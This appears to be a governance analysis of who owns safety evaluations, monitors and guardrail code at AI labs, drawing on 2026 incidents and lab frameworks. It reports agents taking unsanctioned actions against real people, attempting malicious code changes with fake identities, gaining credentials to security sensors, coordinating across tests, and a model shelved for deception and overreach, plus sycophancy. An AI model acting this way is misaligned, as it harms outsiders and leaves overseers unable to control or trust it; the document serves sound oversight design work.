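The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems on July 28, during a routine test of cyberattack skills. The team investigated and found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that these included an attempt to add malicious code to an open-source project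 and the creation of fake online identities. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted the code change.

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, turned off the classifiers that block help with cyberattacks, and not told the models to stay off the internet. It had also set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and thinks this pushed the models toward more drastic methods. Unsolvable tasks have now played a part in two incidents in one month. AISI told Cyber Daily that it had previously been unclear whether a model with alignment training, which teaches models to behave as their developers intend, needed explicit instructions about such limits.

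This assumption put part of the responsibility on Anthropic. AISI controlled what the model could reach but relied on Anthropic's training to keep it from attacking strangers. Anthropic could equally have relied on AISI to contain a model with its classifiers off. The published accounts don't make clear whether Anthropic had to approve the test conditions.

Anthropic's first public response focused on the testing, calling for a broader discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely. Both organizations then turned to the model's behavior. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack, and Anthropic has said it plans its own assessment of the records from AISI's test. AISI has also acknowledged mistakes in its setup, but accepting a share of the blame afterwards does not show that the organizations had agreed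 beforehand who would stop the test.

The attack failed partly because the person with the right to approve changes resisted pressure. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the open-source developer refused the malicious change, even though the agent had used fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. Complaints about xz Utils had put similar pressure on Lasse Collin, who gave way.

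AISI is adding real-time monitoring to future tests, so before July it probably relied on reading transcripts afterwards. It has since searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behavior.

The division between two organizations can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had a similar problem when it controlled both the model and the test. In separate evaluations, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. A single organization can also assume a boundary exists without checking.

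### A release that OpenAI stopped

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users asked (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the scope users had authorized and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

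Some testers had doubts about GPT-4o, but no release test measured its sycophancy. After that episode, OpenAI said that deception would become a reason to block a launch. It kept this promise with Astra, testing for the faults its researchers were worried about and acting on the results.

The case also bears on the concern that OpenAI's safety teams now report to a vice president who oversees research as well. The company still shelved a model two months after that change. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure. The Hugging Face break-in was recent, state attorneys general were asking questions, and one of the internal models that had attacked OpenAI's systems in July belonged to the same family as Astra. We can't tell whether the same tests would have stopped a release under less pressure.

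Jain is the only person the accounts of these five cases link by name to the relevant check. Jain spoke for the Astra decision, but the public reports don't identify who had the final say. In OpenAI's normal process, an internal group of safety leaders advises the company's leadership, and a board committee oversees safety. Waiting also set OpenAI back only modestly, because it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A check that delayed a product for a year would come under much more pressure.

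### Three kinds of failure

The next table gives the answers to the four questions.

| Case | Who could change the component | Who had to approve | Who was watching | Does the account name an owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's system prompt | At least one person, without review | A reviewer, whom the editor bypassed | Automated systems, then users | No |
| GPT-4o update | Staff who combined several training changes | OpenAI, with no test for sycophancy | Staff monitoring early use | No |
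| OpenAI's cyberattack test | OpenAI staff, and agents once they controlled a shared service | On-call staff let the test continue; the accounts don't identify who approved the restart | Security tools, with little monitoring of reasoning | No |
| AISI's cyberattack test | AISI staff, who set the conditions | AISI; Anthropic's part is unclear | AISI's security team | AISI as an organization, but no person |
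| GPT-6.1 Astra release | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from safety leaders | Researchers testing for deception and overreach | Jain speaks for the decision |

One person was able to edit Grok's prompt alone. Adding an owner would not have helped unless the system that runs the prompt had also blocked unreviewed edits.

Nobody owned the risk of sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The testers' doubts reached the people who decided on the launch, so a lack of information was not the main problem. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of those doubts, but it had no measure of sycophancy to weigh against the favorable trial. In its account, OpenAI mentions nobody who was responsible for that risk.

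In OpenAI's cyberattack test, the boundary between owners was unclear. Several groups each had important information, but no one person combined it. At AISI, the boundary was between organizations, and each could expect the other's precautions to work.

This sorting is a judgment, and some cases fit more than one category. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have owned the risk that agents would cooperate across tests, so its July failure could also count as a risk without an owner. One way to separate the two categories is to ask whether the decision-makers lacked a warning or had one but lacked a reason to act on it. The leaders handling the July incident lacked a warning. xAI's own rewrite of Grok's prompt in July 2025 fits none of the categories, because the prompt had an owner who wanted the change.

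### What each view would have predicted

Supporters of concentrated ownership would have expected the GPT-4o failure, in which several separately tested changes upset a balance that no one was clearly responsible for. They could also explain part of the July failure at OpenAI, because the team that saw the agents' messages in May might have passed on what it knew if it had been clear whom to tell. But the measured evidence for this view concerns mistakes people make in code they rarely edit, and unfamiliar editors don't seem to have caused either of the July incidents. Grok's case could support or weaken this view, depending on who made the edit.

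Somebody noticed each problem, as advocates of many reviewers would have predicted. X's users noticed Grok's replies, OpenAI's testers noticed a change in GPT-4o, and OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' messages weeks before the break-in. But in the two OpenAI cases, noticing the problem early did not prevent the harm. OpenAI's on-call staff did investigate in July, so that failure isn't a simple example of diffusion of responsibility. They made their decision without knowing what another team had seen. Adding observers would have helped only if their observations had reached the same person.

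The Astra decision and the open-source developer's refusal fit the view that a component should have a named owner and separate reviewers. In both cases, people who had not made the change examined it, and someone with the power to refuse it did. The failures fit this view too, since Grok's editor could avoid review and GPT-4o's testers could only advise. But the view fits partly because it is hard to refute. Its supporters can always reply that a reviewer who failed lacked knowledge, independence or authority. The strongest evidence against it would be a case in which a well-informed reviewer, with a real veto and no stake in the release, approved something that turned out badly, and none of these five cases is like that.

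No view of ownership by itself would have predicted that unsolvable tasks would lead agents to attack outsiders. Code owners and reviewers look for mistakes in the code, but what happened in both July evaluations depended on how models behaved when a task went wrong.

### How much weight the cases can bear

These cases are few, and we know about them because they became public. We don't know how many tests and filters with no clear owner worked without trouble. If 80% of the components at AI developers lacked a clear owner and ownership had no effect on failures, four failures chosen at random would all involve components without a clear owner 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If 50% lacked one, this would happen 6% of the time. Nobody outside the labs knows which share is closer to the truth.

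This small group also leaves out many incidents. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens across all the major AI companies, and Meta has said that its models hacked real systems during testing. A fuller set might include failures that had a strong, named owner, which none of these did. The public accounts may also omit owners who existed, because companies have good reason not to expose employees to public blame.

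The organizations involved wrote most of the evidence. OpenAI's report on July followed an investigation that included outside lawyers, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company the same week. A company in that position will be very careful in how it describes who knew what. AISI also investigated its own test.

METR's report is more independent, but it covers less of the ownership question than its title might suggest. OpenAI limited the study to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the warnings in May, and also excluded its own investigation and remedies. OpenAI could redact nonpublic information, although METR found no important redaction that the report doesn't disclose. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its researchers acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that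 this affected some of their drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, which mostly concern the agents. The account of which OpenAI staff knew about the messages, and when, comes from OpenAI alone.

METR has called for companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings. According to The Decoder, the proposal's central questions are what drove the models' behavior and how training and deployment produced it. An investigator could answer both without finding out who had the authority to stop a test. Anthropic's agreement with METR about its own incidents gives investigators more scope to find that out. For an initial eight weeks, METR may examine records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. Its investigators could therefore ask who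 was supposed to check the internet connection, and whether that person knew.

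## How to allocate evaluations, monitoring and guardrail code

Every leading lab has written rules on who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The published rules are much vaguer about who maintains a test harness, answers alerts or approves an edit to a filter. Grok's prompt edit and both of the July 2026 incidents began in this kind of work.

### Who decides at the labs

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the checks on dangerous abilities and recommends safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then advises management on whether release is safe enough. The group can't block a release. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI began rewriting the framework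 after the Hugging Face break-in but still used it in September to classify Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyberattack ability, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's specialists assess the risks of its models and draft a report every three to six months, and other staff criticize the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to carry out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

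The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to risks other developers already create. A lab would like to believe this argument, so it makes sense to require a second opinion. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the case depends heavily on it.

The officer approves development and release decisions, reviews major contracts, and receives reports that staff have broken the policy. A complaint could therefore reach the person who approved the decision. To address this, Anthropic lets staff complain to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and has a board member receive complaints about the officer. Its procedures don't cover a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

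Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind tests a model before its first external release, and "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework doesn't identify that function. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the framework's one-paragraph governance section thin. Google (2026) is more specific in its responsibility report. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and a council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, the parent company, complements it.

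These rules apply mainly around a release. Google reviews safeguards before external releases and the riskiest internal uses, but not before further development. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only for models that reach the Critical level. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so a check at release would have come too late.

### The EU's rule and the three lines of defence

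The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail on who should do what. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and a similar law in California.

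Signatories of the Code agree to assign four responsibilities for severe risks: owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, overseeing the whole process, and assuring the board that the process works. The Code describes an arrangement that is presumed sufficient. Executives who run research or product development own the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must not run research or products, supports and monitors them. A board committee oversees both, and an internal audit team, with outside help where appropriate, checks that the process works.

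OpenAI's reorganization put research and safety under one vice president, Mia Glaese. If she were also the executive who monitors risk, OpenAI would not match the arrangement in the Code. It could give that job to someone else, or argue that it meets the commitment in another way.

The Code resembles the "three lines of defence", a model from banking and other industries that Jonas Schuett adapted to AI in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams manage the risks of their own work, risk and compliance staff advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. Schuett mainly argues that assigning these roles exposes gaps, such as a risk that two teams each think the other covers. The agents' message board at OpenAI was a gap of this kind. But nobody has measured whether the model prevents failures at AI labs.

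### Evaluators inside the labs

All of these people work for the lab or sit on its board. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs also let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further two months later, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training.

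Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-level access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

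The terms of Transluce's pilot assessment with OpenAI show how much control a lab can keep over an outside check. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the published report, and Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, controls the rest of the text, and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It will also send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, and can take disputes to that committee.

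Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's summary of the project's terms, which bar OpenAI from removing a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An investigator asking who had the authority to stop a test would depend heavily on what employees say.

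None of these evaluators can stop a release, and some proposed laws would not give evaluators that power either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a framework for mandatory government testing before release in which the evaluator could not block a model. The developer could release the model if the evaluator missed a deadline, so a short-staffed agency would hardly delay releases.

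Congress is now considering stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would also place government evaluators inside labs, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

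| Arrangement | Who runs the check | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own staff, with review by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board |
| Anthropic | Its own specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, whose approval is mandatory only if the case rests on risks that rivals already create |
| Google DeepMind | Its own staff, with outside experts as needed | An unnamed governance function; the Launch Review forum approves releases | Not specified |
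| EU Code | Research and product teams, with a separate executive monitoring them | Executives who own the risk | Board committee |
| Three lines of defence | Research and product teams, then risk staff, then auditors | Senior managers | Board |
| Amodei's plan | The lab, outside testers and embedded evaluators | The lab | Government |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The lab and government evaluators inside it | The lab | Commerce Department regulator |

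### Three ways to assign a component

Whatever its high-level rules, a lab has to make somebody responsible for each test, detector and filter. That could be the team that builds the model or product, or a central safety team. A third option is to combine a central owner with required approval from reviewers in other teams and checks by outsiders. The next table compares these options in general terms. The ratings are judgements, and they vary by component.

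| | Model or product team | Central safety team | Central owner with reviewers elsewhere and an outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the model and its users, but less about threats | Knows the threats, but less about the product | Combines both, if reviewers read carefully |
| Independence from release pressure | Low | Higher, unless its manager also runs the launch | Highest |
| Continuity | Weak, because teams move on after a launch | Good until several people resign together | Good, because several teams know the code |
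| Power to block | Can delay its own launch but rarely wants to | Often only advisory | Strong if approval is mandatory |
| Speed of repair | Fast | Slower, especially at night | Slowest, unless there is an emergency rule |

### Evaluations

A safety evaluation involves writing the test, running it, setting the score that triggers action, and deciding whether to release the model. A team that does all four jobs judges its own work. The arguments for who should do each job are different.

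Writing a test mostly takes knowledge of the threat. A biologist can identify the step where amateurs trying to grow a dangerous microbe usually fail, but the engineers who trained the model probably can't. This favors a central team with specialists in each kind of risk. The test harness is ordinary software, so the evidence from Qt and OpenStack applies fairly directly, and someone who already knows the code should review it.

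That reviewer should also check that each task has a solution. Unsolvable tasks contributed to both July incidents. The lab could require a worked solution for every task, or a written reason for including a task without one.

Testing a model well for a dangerous ability requires knowing which tools and instructions get the best performance from it. The people who trained the model know this, but they also want to release it, so they hope for a low score. If a bug cut off the model's answers and lowered the score, they could mistake it for good news. The central team should therefore run the test, and an engineer from the model team should confirm that the model had its full tools and settings. Google promises to provide suitable tools and computing power in its own tests, because users will add them later. After the test, somebody who took no part in running it should read a sample of the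 answers.

The lab should set the threshold before anyone sees a score. Suppose it will add safeguards if a model solves at least 50% of 100 tasks, and the model solves 52. If the team that ran the test then drops five of the solved tasks as flawed, the score becomes 47 out of 95, or 49.5%, and the model needs no new safeguards. Each decision might be honest, but nobody has a reason to look for flaws in the tasks the model failed.

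Rerunning the test has the same effect. If the model has an independent 52% chance of succeeding at each task, a single run has about a 31% chance of scoring below 50. Three extra runs give a 67% chance of at least one such score. A person outside the model team should therefore own the threshold, and the lab should fix the number of runs and the rules for dropping tasks in advance.

The last job, the release decision, belongs to senior management because it involves weighing risks against benefits that a test doesn't measure. The important question is whether anyone else must agree. Suppose a chief executive and a safety officer would each approve one in five dangerous models. If they judged independently, both would approve only 4% of dangerous models. But if half of each person's mistakes came from a shared cause, such as fear of losing to a rival, the common-cause formula gives about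 11%. Requiring the officer's approval still helps, but much less if the chief executive chose the officer and can dismiss them. An outside evaluator doesn't share all of those pressures.

Repairs to evaluations are seldom urgent, so speed matters less here than for the other components. Continuity matters more, because labs want to compare this year's model with last year's on the same test, and a model team that breaks up after each launch can't easily maintain that test. A central owner with required reviewers is the best choice, as long as the reviewers include the people who know the model best.

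Outsiders can then audit the tests themselves, which takes less work than repeating them. Transluce's pilot does this by examining the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Anthropic's policy is weaker, requiring an outside review of a risk report only if a covered model could automate AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version. The trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers get about 30 days, and the board and the trust may finish their own review first. Outside reviewers can't delay a launch, though they can embarrass the company.

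### Monitoring

Building a detector and answering its alerts should be separate jobs, because the people who answer alerts have a strong reason to want fewer of them. Suppose a lab's agents run a million sessions a day, and ten of them involve serious misconduct. A detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand, so it raises about 1,009 alerts a day, of which fewer than 1% are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the lab needs 21 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

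Now suppose the responders can adjust the detector. They raise its threshold so that it flags only one harmless session in ten thousand, but it then catches only five of the ten bad sessions. Alerts fall to 105, which two or three people can handle. The work gets easier, but missed cases rise from one a day to five, and nobody sees them.

The person who owns the threshold should therefore answer for what the detector misses, and somebody has to test the detector to measure those misses. A lab could stage misconduct in a sealed environment and count how often the detector catches it. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, METR has already tested OpenAI's monitors this way and has provisionally agreed to do so again.

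Product teams know what ordinary use looks like. A hospital's software might send thousands of questions about lethal doses, and only the team that works with the hospital can explain that this is normal. But monitoring also covers the lab's own research, where the person who must explain an alert may be running the test that caused it. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by models and employees. The owner of such a system may have to investigate senior researchers, so the EU Code's rule makes sense here, and the owner should report to an executive who doesn't run research.

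Each alert needs one named responder on a rota, because people leave alerts in a shared queue for each other to handle. Staffing one seat at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays. A product team of six can't do this and still build its product, so a central team has to answer alerts, with a contact in each product team who can explain unusual activity.

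The responder should be able to stop a test or suspend an account without asking permission. Restarting should require approval from someone outside both the evaluation team and the response team who has read every earlier alert about the same test. In July, OpenAI resumed its tests while the leaders handling the incident were unaware of what other staff had already noticed. Under this rule, the person approving the restart would have seen the warnings from May, June and July together. The rule would delay testing by some hours when an alarm was false.

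The monitor also needs protection from whatever it watches. In July, OpenAI's agents gained access to credentials for the company's security sensors. The monitoring team should hold its credentials in a system that neither the researchers nor their agents can read, which is easier if the team isn't part of the research organization.

### Guardrail code

The measured evidence is most useful for filters, prompts and settings, because these are small pieces of software that many people want to edit. The Windows findings suggest that a filter with many occasional editors is a cause for concern. The review data from Qt and OpenStack suggest that the lab can let these people edit if someone familiar with the filter approves each change. So the product team should write the changes it needs, and a central maintainer should own the filter and train reviewers in several teams.

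A lab can use stored requests to decide who needs to review a change to a filter. Before an edit takes effect, the system replays several thousand past requests through the old and new versions. If the new version still blocks every request that the old one blocked, one trained reviewer is enough. If it lets any of them through, the filter's maintainer must approve the change too. The engineer who raised the threshold for her medical product would have found out within minutes that some questions about poisons were now getting answers. The replay can't replace the reviewer, because an attacker may phrase a request in a way that the stored ones don't cover.

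System prompts need the same treatment, even though anyone can write them. xAI had a review process for Grok's prompt, but at least one person could bypass it. The servers that run the model should accept only prompt versions with a recorded approval, and regularly check that the running prompt matches the approved one. Anthropic recommends that labs with models able to automate research prevent even the chief executive from getting around their internal rules on use. Few companies will be comfortable with that, but if the chief executive can edit a prompt alone, nobody else has to review the change.

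Some changes exempt a customer from a guardrail indefinitely. Anthropic, for example, lets certain trusted users bypass its classifiers, and its Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The team selling to a customer shouldn't also decide whether that customer is trustworthy. Each exemption should have an owner in the central team and an expiry date, since the customer's circumstances may change.

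Google requires staff to send its governance function any material update to a model's safety case, the argument that the model's safeguards are adequate. But a series of small edits, each too minor to report, can weaken a filter substantially. The maintainer should compare the current filter every month with the last version that the lab approved as a whole.

Speed matters most in emergencies. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI changed its system prompt on a Sunday night, before it restored the old model. If every prompt change had needed to wait for its owner, users would have had the sycophantic model for longer. The engineer on call should be able to restore the last approved version or make a filter stricter, but not loosen it. Stricter filters can also do harm, for example by refusing a nurse's question about an overdose, so the stricter setting should expire after a day unless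 the maintainer approves it.

An owner who works 40 hours a week is at work about a quarter of the time, so most faults that begin at random times will begin while the owner is away. If every urgent change to a filter needs its owner's approval, engineers will learn to bypass the rule.

### A worked assignment

The table applies these conclusions to a large lab. Entries marked with a dagger rest on measurements of ordinary software. The others are judgements, some supported by an incident at an AI developer.

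| Job | Owner | Deputy | Required reviewer | Who may overrule | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an evaluation | Specialist in that risk, central safety team | Second engineer who has rerun the test without help † | Engineer who knows the harness and did not write the test † | Head of safety | Outside evaluator |
| Running it | Test operator, central safety team | Second trained operator † | Engineer from the model team, on settings only | Security responder, who may stop the run | Outside evaluator, by reading a sample of answers |
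| Setting the threshold | Head of safety | Head of another risk area | Outside specialist in that risk | Board safety committee | Outside evaluator |
| Deciding on release | Chief executive | None; the release waits | Head of safety, whose refusal blocks it | Board safety committee, with written reasons | Outside evaluator, with full access to the evidence |
| Building detectors | Monitoring lead | Second engineer on the team † | Engineer who knows the detector † | Head of safety | Outside testers who stage misconduct |
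| Answering alerts | Responder on duty, by name † | Next person on the rota | Somebody outside both teams, before a restart | Heads of safety and security together | Internal auditors |
| Ordinary guardrail edits, including prompts | Filter's maintainer | Trained reviewer in another team † | Trained reviewer who did not write the change † | Head of safety | Internal auditors |
| Emergency guardrail edits | Engineer on call | Next person on the rota | Filter's maintainer, within a day | Filter's maintainer | Internal auditors, who read every one |

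Only eight of the forty entries have a dagger, and the evidence behind them varies. The review data support choosing reviewers who know the code, but show only an association. Studies of open-source projects that lost their main developers support having deputies. The only dagger in the owner column comes from Meta's trial, which measured how quickly code was reviewed, not defects or alerts. There is no good measurement of whether a filter with a named owner fails less often than one without an owner.

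This assignment gives the head of safety a lot of power, with a role in six of the table's eight rows. The lab should therefore choose a head of safety who reports to the chief executive and whom only the board can dismiss. A head who reports to the vice president of research would lack the independence that the assignment depends on.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is cost. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. That is a large expense for a lab that spends billions of dollars on computing, and the lab must also pay for staff. The ownership rules cost much less. Suppose a lab makes 200 guardrail edits a month and the replay sends 30 of them to a maintainer, who spends an hour on each. That takes less than a week of one engineer's time. A small company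 with one safety engineer doesn't have enough staff to fill the table, and would do better to hire outside reviewers and limit what its agents can reach.

Delay is harder to dismiss because it affects competition. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. If a careful lab waits and a careless one doesn't, people may end up using the careless lab's model. Anthropic makes this argument in its policy, and it no longer promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other labs don't. But the argument applies to rules that delay a release for months. It is much weaker against a one-day review of a filter change, and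 it doesn't apply to naming someone to respond to an alert.

Product engineers often object that central safety teams lose touch with the product, so that specialists who never talk to a hospital will write filters that annoy nurses. They also object that product teams will come to regard safety as somebody else's job. That is less of a danger where somebody in the product organization still holds the risk, as in the EU Code's model arrangement, which makes the heads of research and product responsible for the risks they create. Losing touch with the product is a real problem, and requiring product engineers to write their own guardrail changes is one way to reduce it. A lab could also move engineers between product and safety teams for six months at a time, but the safety team would lose some independence, because an engineer who expects to return to the product team may hesitate to block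 its launch.

Each outside evaluator with employee-like access is one more insider who could leak a model's weights, so OpenAI has a fair reason to screen them. But a lab that chooses its evaluators can choose lenient ones. To prevent this, Anthropic proposed in June that the government rate evaluators and assign them to labs, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. The question of who chooses evaluators is already urgent, because Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

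Finally, a table with forty entries could spread responsibility too thinly. A maintainer may approve a change without reading it closely because an auditor will see it later, and the auditor may assume that the maintainer read it. The owner column can prevent this only if the owner answers for the result even when everyone else has approved the change. A lab could check by staging a failure and separately asking each person in the row whose job it was to stop it. If they name different people, the table has not made ownership clear in practice.
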